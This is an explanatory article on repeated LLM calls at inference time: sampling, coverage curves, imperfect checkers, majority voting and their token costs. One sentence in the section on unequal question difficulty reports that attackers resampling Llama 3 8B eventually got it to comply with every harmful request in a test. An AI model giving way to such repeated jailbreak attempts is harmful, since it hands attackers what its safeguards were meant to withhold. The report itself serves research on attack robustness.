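# Repeated LLM calls at inference time: when sampling, voting and self-refinement raise accuracy, and when more calls stop helping

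## What repeated calls are and what they cost

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text in reply. A call is one request to the model and the response it generates. Repeated calling means sending the model several requests about the same question and using the responses to produce one answer. Some methods send the identical question many times and pick from the answers. Others show the model its earlier answer and ask for a critique or a better version. Both approaches use more computing at the time of use and leave the model unchanged.

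Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, uses "inference-time scaling" and "test-time scaling" to mean the same thing: allocating more compute and time during inference, the stage at which a trained model generates text. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from test-time learning, in which a deployed system changes its own parameters, prompts or memory in response to what it encounters. Extra calls typically leave no lasting change in the model.

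### Why the same question gets different answers

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which in English are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. One mathematical solution in Vals AI's *MATH 500* was about 10,000 characters long, or 2,700 tokens, which is a little under four characters per token. The model generates one token at a time. For each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token and appends it to the text.

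Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%. At 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is chosen when the top scores are very close. Vals AI set the temperature to 0 wherever it could, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet required a temperature of 1 for reasoning and OpenAI's o1 didn't allow the temperature to be set.

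One different token early on can change much of a response, because every later token depends on the text so far. Such differences can grow over a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. An instruction to work step by step is often enough to produce one. A model that sets up an equation differently in line two may get a different number in line ten. It may also reach the same number by another route, which is why voting is worth trying.

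The variation between runs is large enough to see in ordinary testing. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI selected 138 problems from a set of 500 programming tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently over 64 independent runs. A single run on one of those problems is weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Parallel calls, sequential calls and longer thinking

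In *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) define parallel scaling as generating several responses to one problem and then applying an aggregation function, a rule that turns the set into a final answer. Each response is a sample, and *N* is the number of samples for one question. The samples don't depend on each other, so they can all be generated at the same time. At least one sample has to be right, and the aggregation function has to select it. The function may be a majority vote over the final answers, or it may use a checker, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model.

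In sequential scaling, each call reads earlier output. Zhang and colleagues write this as a recurrence in which the next state is a function of the problem and the current state. The standard example is self-refinement, where the model drafts an answer, criticises it, rewrites it, and may repeat the cycle. Unlike an independent sample, a later call can build on something useful in an earlier one, but it can also carry over a mistake. Many systems combine sequential and parallel calls, for example by drawing several drafts and revising only the promising ones.

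Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought within a single call and to determine when to stop and answer. Zhang and colleagues call this internal scaling, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the same division into parallel, sequential and internal scaling. Users can often adjust the amount of thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, for example, lists five effort settings, from low to max.

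The distinction between repeated calls and longer reasoning within one call matters when counting tokens, because a single call to a reasoning model can use many of them. In Vals AI's *AIME* results, on competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off used about 1,310 tokens and 17 seconds per question and got 76.88% right. With thinking on, it used about 17,740 tokens and three and a half minutes per question and got 95.42% right. Both results come from single calls, but the calls with thinking on used about 13.5 times as many tokens. Anyone comparing "one call" with "ten calls" therefore needs to know which kind of call was used. A user can also combine the two approaches by sampling a reasoning model ten times.

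### The test sets

Most experiments on repeated calls measure accuracy on a small number of public benchmarks. Five of them come up again and again.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need several steps of basic arithmetic. *SPOT* (2026) gives the size of its test portion as 1,319.
- MATH-500 holds 500 problems which, according to *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026), its makers drew uniformly at random from MATH, a larger collection of competition problems.
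- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. Each year brings two papers of 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page explains the selection: the expert validators answered correctly, and at most one in three non-experts did.
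- SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project and runs tests on the code it writes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes the version in widest use, 500 tasks that human reviewers had screened.

All five benchmarks are now saturated or close to it, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test hardly separates them. The top scores in Vals AI's 2026 tables are 96.40% on MATH-500, 98.13% on AIME and 95.45% on GPQA Diamond, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on these three. GSM8K is easier than any of them, and leading models had nearly solved it by 2024. For SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's co-creator Ofir Press gave a top score of 93.9% in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

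Faulty tasks and training contamination are worse problems for SWE-bench Verified than its ceiling. OpenAI had engineers review the 138 problems that o3 could not reliably solve, and they found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, which is evidence that those tasks were in its training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which it later recorded a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

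Extra calls can only fix questions the model would otherwise get wrong. If one call already scores 98%, sampling or revising can add at most two points, so the informative experiments on these tests mostly involve older or smaller models. Small gains are also harder to trust, because one question on a 30-question AIME is worth 3.3 points. Vals AI therefore ran each model eight times on each year's exam and averaged the scores. Results from different testers can vary by a similar amount. GPT-5 scored 96.0% on MATH-500 at Vals AI, while Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives 99.4% for the same model at high effort.

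### Four measures of cost

Counting calls is the easiest way to measure cost but the least informative, because the amount of text generated varies between thinking and non-thinking modes and between models on the same task. On one MATH-500 problem, DeepSeek R1 produced 26,242 characters and o3 Mini produced about 10,000.

Generated tokens usually make up most of the bill. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and its larger and smaller GPT-6 models have the same one-to-five price ratio. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that choosing an answer by voting uses no additional model tokens, whereas having a model judge can cost as much as generating another answer.

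Input tokens are cheap individually but add up in sequential methods, because the model has no memory between calls and the user has to resend the history each time. Epoch AI notes that token use on its coding tasks therefore grows quadratically with the number of calls. Caching reduces this cost by letting the provider process the beginning of a request once and reuse the result for other requests that begin with the same text. *JevSpawn* (2026) gives the saving as (*B* − 1) × *n* input tokens for *B* parallel requests that share their first *n* tokens. OpenAI bills cached input for its GPT-6 models at a tenth of the normal input rate, and Anthropic charges as little as a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2.

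Waiting time depends on the longest chain of steps that must run in order. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) approximates it by counting tokens on the longest thread, and by that measure a vote among parallel samples still takes as long as one full answer. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) measured the delay on a task where the model revises documents it has produced in conversation. The sequential method's delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of calls. The parallel method had to wait only for its slowest sample, and its delay stayed below 1.5 times the baseline's even as the number of samples increased.

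That result assumes enough hardware to run the samples side by side. On a busy machine, twenty long answers compete for the same memory bandwidth, and a short chain of revisions can finish first. *CoRefine* (2026) reports that a refinement method averaging 2.7 rounds achieved a 63% speed-up over a vote among 20 samples, though in one of its comparisons, on AIME 2024, the time fell by only 12%. Users who can wait longer for results can use batch processing, for which Anthropic halves its token prices. Independent samples can all go into one batch, whereas a chain of revisions would have to wait for a new batch at every step.

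### Seven calls, two bills

Suppose a question has 200 tokens, each answer 300 and each critique 150, ignoring the few tokens of instructions. To draw seven independent samples, the model processes the question seven times, for 1,400 input tokens, and generates 2,100 output tokens.

Three rounds of self-refinement also take seven calls: one for the first answer, then one critique and one rewrite per round. In this example, each critique call takes the question and the latest answer as input, and each rewrite call takes the question and all earlier answers and critiques.

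| Call | Input tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answer | 200 | 300 |
| First critique | 500 | 150 |
| First rewrite | 650 | 300 |
| Second critique | 500 | 150 |
| Second rewrite | 1,100 | 300 |
| Third critique | 500 | 150 |
| Third rewrite | 1,550 | 300 |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,650 |

Refinement uses more than three times as many input tokens as sampling but about a fifth fewer output tokens, since critiques are shorter than answers. At the GPT-6 Sol prices, without caching, the seven samples cost 2.38 cents and the refinement costs 2.65 cents. If the provider caches prompts this short, the two costs would be within a few percent of each other. With enough hardware to run the samples in parallel, they finish in the time it takes to write 300 tokens, while the refinement has to write 1,650 tokens in sequence, five and a half times as many.

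The balance shifts as rounds accumulate. For a question of *q* tokens, answers of *a*, critiques of *c* and *K* rounds, the refinement loop makes 2*K* + 1 calls and uses

$$\text{input} = q + K(2q + a) + \tfrac{1}{2}K(K+1)(a + c)$$

$$\text{output} = a + K(a + c)$$

The squared term arises because each rewrite call includes every earlier answer and critique in its input. At ten rounds, the loop makes 21 calls and uses 31,950 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens, for about 11.2 cents without caching. Twenty-one independent samples use 4,200 input tokens and 6,300 output tokens, for about 7.1 cents. A developer can avoid the quadratic growth by sending each rewrite call only the latest answer and its critique. This cuts the three-round total from 5,000 input tokens to 3,650, but the model no longer sees earlier attempts.

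Sampling needs more calls if a vote can't select the answer. If a model judges each of the seven samples by reading the question and the answer and writing a 150-token verdict, the total rises to 14 calls, 4,900 input tokens and 3,150 generated tokens. That is about the same input as the refinement loop and nearly double the output, but the wait is still only the time it takes to generate 450 tokens.

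## Sampling until one answer is right, and the checker this needs

Suppose each sample has the same chance *p* of answering a question correctly. The samples are independent, so the chance that all *N* are wrong is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

At *p* = 0.05, it takes 14 samples for a 50% chance of at least one right answer, 45 for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance. Each extra sample helps less than the one before, because it only makes a difference if all the earlier ones were wrong. The first sample adds 5 percentage points and the hundredth adds 0.03.

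Coverage, also written pass@*N*, is the share of test questions for which at least one of *N* samples is right. It equals the accuracy of a system with a perfect checker, one that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Without a checker, high coverage can mean very little, because random guessing can also achieve it. GPQA questions have four options, so ten random guesses per question would cover about 94% of them. AIME questions have 1,000 possible answers, but 10,000 random guesses per question would still cover nearly all of them.

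### Questions of unequal difficulty

The formula holds for one question at a time. Putting a test set's average *p* into it gives a number that is too high, often by a lot. For example, a single sample could be right 5% of the time on each of three test sets. In the first, every question has *p* = 0.05. In the second, half the questions have *p* = 0.099 and half have 0.001. In the third, *p* varies smoothly across questions, following a Beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.5 and 9.5.

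| Samples | Coverage, all questions equal | Coverage, two groups | Coverage, smooth spread |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 54.8% | 70.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 81.6% | 90.4% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |

When the problems are split into an easier half and a harder half, 100 samples per problem solve nearly all of the easier half and about a tenth of the harder half. Solving 99.4% of all the problems would take about 4,400 samples per problem instead of 100.

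*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with two or more samples per question, any spread in difficulty lowers the expected share of questions solved below what it would be if all questions were equally hard and average accuracy were the same. The chance that all *N* samples fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the chance that one sample is right. This function is convex, so making one question harder adds more failures than making another equally easier removes. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the set.

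In the smooth-spread column, each tenfold increase in samples divides the unsolved share by about 3.2, taking it from 29.1% to 9.6% to 3.0%. The unsolved share follows a power law, proportional to *N* to the power −0.5. For a single question, however, each new sample multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − *p*, so that chance falls exponentially.

Both can be true at once. After *N* samples, the model has solved nearly all the questions with *p* well above 1/*N* and hardly any of those with *p* well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with *p* under 1/*N*, and how fast it shrinks depends on how many very hard questions there are. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, make this exact. If the density of questions near *p* = 0 behaves like *C* times *p* to the power *b* − 1, then for large *N*

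$$1 - \text{coverage} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in coverage implies this pile-up of hard questions. A small *b* means a big pile. At *b* = 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples, and at *b* = 0.3 it takes ten times as many.

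Without the pile-up, coverage climbs faster. When attackers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, the success rate rose faster than any power law, because every request in the test eventually worked. But no number of samples will solve a question with *p* = 0, so if such questions make up a tenth of the test set, coverage can't exceed 90%.

### Ten thousand samples per problem

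Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made coverage curves popular with *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the programming contest set CodeContests, and a set of 130 mathematical statements to prove in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step. They also gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which the fix changes a single file. Each attempt was a full session of reading and editing code, with many calls to the model.

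On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. On all five tasks, the weaker models with many samples beat a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. Some of the smallest models gained the most, with Pythia-160M rising from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 samples, presumably because their training included less code.

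Sampling a cheap model repeatedly could also save money. Five attempts with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These models and prices are out of date, but the comparison is still worth making with current ones.

The proof checker and the test suites could identify the correct answers on three of the tasks. GSM8K and MATH had no such tool, so Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples on MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting levels off because a right answer that rarely appears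 can't win the vote. A reward model could in principle find that answer, but it would have to score it above thousands of wrong ones, which the model in this study couldn't do.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought behind correct GSM8K answers and judged over 90% of them valid, including most of those on problems the model seldom solved. So even the rare right answers were mostly not lucky guesses, and there was usually good reasoning for a better checker to find.

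The automatic checkers had faults too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could pass code on one run and fail the same code on another. On 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### What a fixed number of attempts cannot show

Few people can afford 10,000 samples per problem, so it is tempting to take a few and extend the curve. Suppose a tester has *n* samples for a question, *c* of them right, and wants the coverage at some smaller number *k*. The standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contain at least one right answer:

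$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of *n* = 10 samples are right, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* = 5 samples is right is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This estimator is unbiased, but it only works for *k* up to *n*.

With one attempt per question, all three test sets in the table above score 5%, so those results can't show whether a hundred samples would cover 55% or 99%. Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The results of *n* attempts per question determine the first *n* moments of the difficulty distribution (its averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ), but apart from special cases, many different coverage curves beyond *n* fit those moments equally well. Only more attempts per question, rather than more questions, can narrow down the curve.

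They measured how bad this gets using the samples Brown and colleagues released. With 16 attempts per MATH problem and no other source of error, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct would leave unsolved after 1,000 samples could be anywhere from 0.09% to 16.8%. In the full data it was 6.7%. For the 70B model, the highest possible value was over 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the range for the 8B model narrowed to 6.6–6.8%. A moderately larger pilot can therefore be enough, but how much larger depends on the test set.

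Forecasters get around this by assuming a shape for the distribution of problem difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted such a distribution to single-attempt success rates, and on synthetic data they recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms. But the assumption can also produce large errors. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to 64 attempts per GSM8K problem and predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 samples, when the full data implied at least 0.09%. Most of the error came from one problem, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

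### Repeated submissions by 2026 models

The models in Brown and colleagues' experiment were weak enough to have much room for improvement. The most useful evidence on stronger models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, from Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task within a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. The answers were not independent samples, because the model could see its previous attempts. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and stopped when it was. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

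The tasks came from five hard test sets. FrontierMath has research-level mathematics problems, TerminalBench has jobs done through a computer's command line, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many fields. HealthBench grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria, and SWE-bench Pro is the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the gain from the first submission to the best level reached, in percentage points, and the number of submissions needed to reach 90% of that gain.

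| Test set | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |

So repeated attempts still improved results on every test, but on three of the five, nearly all of the gain came from the first three or four submissions. After that, the models mostly repeated themselves. Without feedback, at least 92% of the runs on those three tests ended because the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

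In the column without feedback, a task counted as solved if any submission was right, but a user with no checker wouldn't know which one that was. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, but on SWE-bench Pro, models that found a working fix tended to keep it.

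McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that shared the same total number of tokens, again counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3% and on SWE-bench Pro from 67.3% to 70.1%. Tasks in the last two tests take many steps, and a run with a tenth of the budget may end before it makes useful progress. The benefit shrank with newer models on all five tests. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although the test used only 12 problems. Models released since March 2026 are stronger still and probably have less to gain on these tasks. On tasks that they usually fail, more runs still raise the chance of at least one success.

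### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The feedback in that experiment was always correct. Most checkers sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Let *a* be the share of right answers that pass and *b* the share of wrong answers that pass. A sample is right and passes with probability *pa*, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

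$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

When *p* = 0.05, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.05, only 51% of accepted answers are right, even though the checker accepts every right answer and rejects 95% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, on average 50 are right and all of them pass, while 950 are wrong and 47.5 of those pass. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the 51%, because each new sample has the same chance of being right and goes through the same checker.

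Iyengar derives the accuracy after *N* samples when the system returns a randomly chosen accepted answer, or nothing if none passes. Writing *s* for the chance that a sample passes, which is the denominator above, it is

$$\frac{pa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The first factor is the ceiling and the second is the chance that anything has passed at all.

| Samples | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer |
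|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 32.9% | 31.3% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 44.7% | 42.5% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 51.3% | 48.7% |

With few samples, the imperfect checker does nearly as well as a perfect one would. By 50 samples it has almost reached its limit, while coverage has continued to rise, to 92%.

At *p* = 0.05, the odds that a sample is right are 1 to 19. Passing the check multiplies those odds by *a*/*b*, here 20, which gives 20 to 19. The rarer right answers are, the better the checker has to be. For 90% of accepted answers to be right at this *p*, the checker can accept no more than 0.6% of wrong answers. For 99%, it can accept no more than 0.05%.

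False negatives do less harm if the checker has no false positives. A proof checker that runs out of time on half of all valid proofs only doubles the average number of attempts. If the checker does have false positives, false negatives lower *a*/*b* and therefore the ceiling. They also do harm when there are few samples to fall back on. Iyengar looked at a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt, with a model judging each fix. Submitting only the fixes that the judge considered at least 50% likely to be correct cut the success rate to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good fixes and there were no other samples to replace them.

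The ceiling differs between questions because *p* does. On a question the model can't solve, every answer that passes is a false positive, and a system that keeps sampling until something passes will eventually return one. An answer that passes on the first try is therefore more trustworthy than one that passes on the fiftieth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) tested this by having human experts recheck accepted answers to mathematical problems. The share of false positives was higher among answers accepted after more attempts. Model judges rechecking the same answers underestimated the problem.

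### Can a weak model sample its way to the top?

If a weak model's ceiling is below a strong model's single-try accuracy, more sampling cannot close the gap. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found many such cases in programming. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each of which has an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the checker, and the extended tests determined whether a program was really correct. Most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task, and all generated at least 50 per MBPP task.

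One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program generated by the model CodeGen-6B also turned every number into an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests because they used only integers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Several models stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited samples. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, for instance because they broke the requested naming rules more often.

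Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number was often below ten. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. It was zero for some combinations of model and penalty.

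Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a 0.87 probability that an attempt is correct, and 42% as hard, with a probability of 0.13. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. A program that passes is therefore right 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. If a correct program scores 1 and a false positive scores −1, the first attempt yields an average score of 0.45 per task. The second adds only 0.02, because most of the easy tasks are already done. The third subtracts 0.01, because nearly all the remaining tasks are hard and most programs that pass are wrong. If false positives score 0 instead, extra attempts never reduce the number of correct programs, and the curve flattens.

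Iyengar's analysis of the HumanEval data is compatible with the main finding, even though it shows that tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's errors. The original tests let through only 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle and so harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 88% are.

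### How far better checkers help

The conclusion about weak models depends on the checker, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge. A proof checker produces no false positives, so a model with *p* = 0.05 on every question needs 32 samples to match one that is right 80% of the time. With false positives, it can still match the stronger model if fewer than 1.3% of wrong answers pass. Thin test suites often fall far short of that standard, but it can be met. No checker can help with a question for which the weak model never produces a right answer.

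The evidence from mathematics is more favourable to weak models than the programming results. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used the same model to check answers from generators of different strengths, and found that weak generators could nearly match stronger ones once the checker filtered their answers. The gains were largest for weak to medium generators, whose mistakes the checker caught at a high rate while still recognising a fair share of their right answers. This fits Iyengar's finding that crude errors are easier to catch. Sampling a cheap model can therefore work well if the checker is strong enough to spot the errors and cheap enough to be worth running.

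Several groups have tried to build better checkers out of poor ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which uses a small amount of labelled data to work out how to combine the scores of many imperfect judges and reward models. On average, it closed 14.5% of the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers. Iyengar got uneven results with Weaver's scores. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, against about 81% when individual judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than asking one judge once.

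Asking more judges about each answer can also help if their mistakes differ. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, drawn at random from eight judge models. On GPQA, wrong answers passed less often and right ones more often, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points with 64 samples. On MATH-500, accuracy hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers there passed at least six of the eight judges, so a majority of judges accepted them too. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they raise the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, the pass rate rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers (a factor of 1.03).

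*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer-grained scores, repeated evaluation and judging each criterion separately each make a model a better checker, which improves best-of-*N* selection in long tasks involving tools, code, robots or medical decisions.

A user can find out whether a checker is good enough without a large sampling experiment. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and checker, drawing new answers until the checker accepted one, up to ten times. One round of checking on labelled answers, enough to estimate *p*, *a* and *b*, predicted each pairing's gain well, and the prediction was more accurate for the gain after ten attempts than for the gain after three. But the estimate applies only to that pairing. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models using 19 reward models with fixed pass marks, and 16 of the reward models passed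 the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. The difference disappeared when the pass marks were reset so that 90% of each model's right answers passed. A test suite has no pass mark to adjust, so the only remedy after a change of model is to write better tests.

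## Majority voting: what it gains and where it levels off

Many questions have no test suite, proof checker or reliable judge. If the answers are short enough to compare, a system can still sample repeatedly and return the most common answer. This is called majority voting, or self-consistency, the name Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

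### The voting rule

The system sends the same question *N* times at a temperature above 0, extracts the final answer from each response, ignores the reasoning and counts:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Here *aᵢ* is the final answer of sample *i*, and the bracketed term is 1 if that answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise. The winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not a true majority. For example, three votes out of ten are enough if no other answer gets more than two.

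To extract each answer, Wang and colleagues gave the model worked examples ending in "The answer is", then took whatever followed those words in its output. Equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 have to count as one answer, or the vote splits. Majority voting is hard to apply to essays or programs because two good ones rarely match word for word.

One question asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B took the top-scoring token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first working out that the second stop was at mile 45. An answer's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in it, so the answer reached by taking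 the top-scoring tokens may not be the most probable one. Voting estimates each answer's total probability from how often the answer appears among the sampled responses.

### Why scattered errors lose

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A single sample is wrong more often than right, but the right answer is still the most common, so a large enough vote will almost always return it. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

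Majority voting relies on wrong answers differing from each other. This is plausible for arithmetic, where many mistakes are possible and each tends to give a different number. It is less plausible when a question contains a trap that leads most attempts to the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so voting helps only if the model is already right more than half the time.

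### The modal-answer ceiling

As *N* grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give. The chance that the vote is right therefore approaches 100% if the modal answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Even when the modal answer is wrong, coverage approaches 100% as long as the right answer has a nonzero probability. Accuracy on a test set converges to the share of questions whose modal answer is right, a fixed limit that Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

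For example, take a test in which 60% of the questions are like the first one above, where the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. The other 40% are like the second, where it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time. One sample per question gets 36% of the test right on average, a vote over a very large number of samples gets 60%, and a perfect checker choosing from those same samples would get 100%.

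How quickly the vote converges depends mostly on the gap between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The table gives the chance that a vote returns the right answer when each call has a 40% chance of producing it. In the middle column, the four wrong answers have a 15% chance each. In the last column, one wrong answer has a 30% chance, and the remaining 30% is spread over wrong answers that never repeat. A coin toss settles ties.

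| Samples | Right at 40%, four rivals at 15% | Right at 40%, one rival at 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 55% | 57% |
| 10 | 69% | 65% |
| 20 | 84% | 70% |
| 40 | 96% | 78% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 88% |

Coverage is already 99.4% after ten samples in both cases. Drawing the right answer once takes far fewer samples than establishing that it is the most common answer.

Write *p* with subscripts 1 and 2 for the probabilities of the modal answer and its closest rival, and δ for the difference between them. After *N* samples the modal answer leads that rival by *N*δ votes on average, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of *N*(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − δ²). To be ahead 95% of the time, it needs roughly

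$$N \approx \frac{2.7\,(p_1 + p_2 - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

samples. For 40% against 30% this is about 190 samples, and for 40% against 38% it is about 5,300. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) derives a similar rule, also with δ² in the denominator, to explain why voting levels off while coverage keeps rising. Halving the gap takes about four times as many samples.

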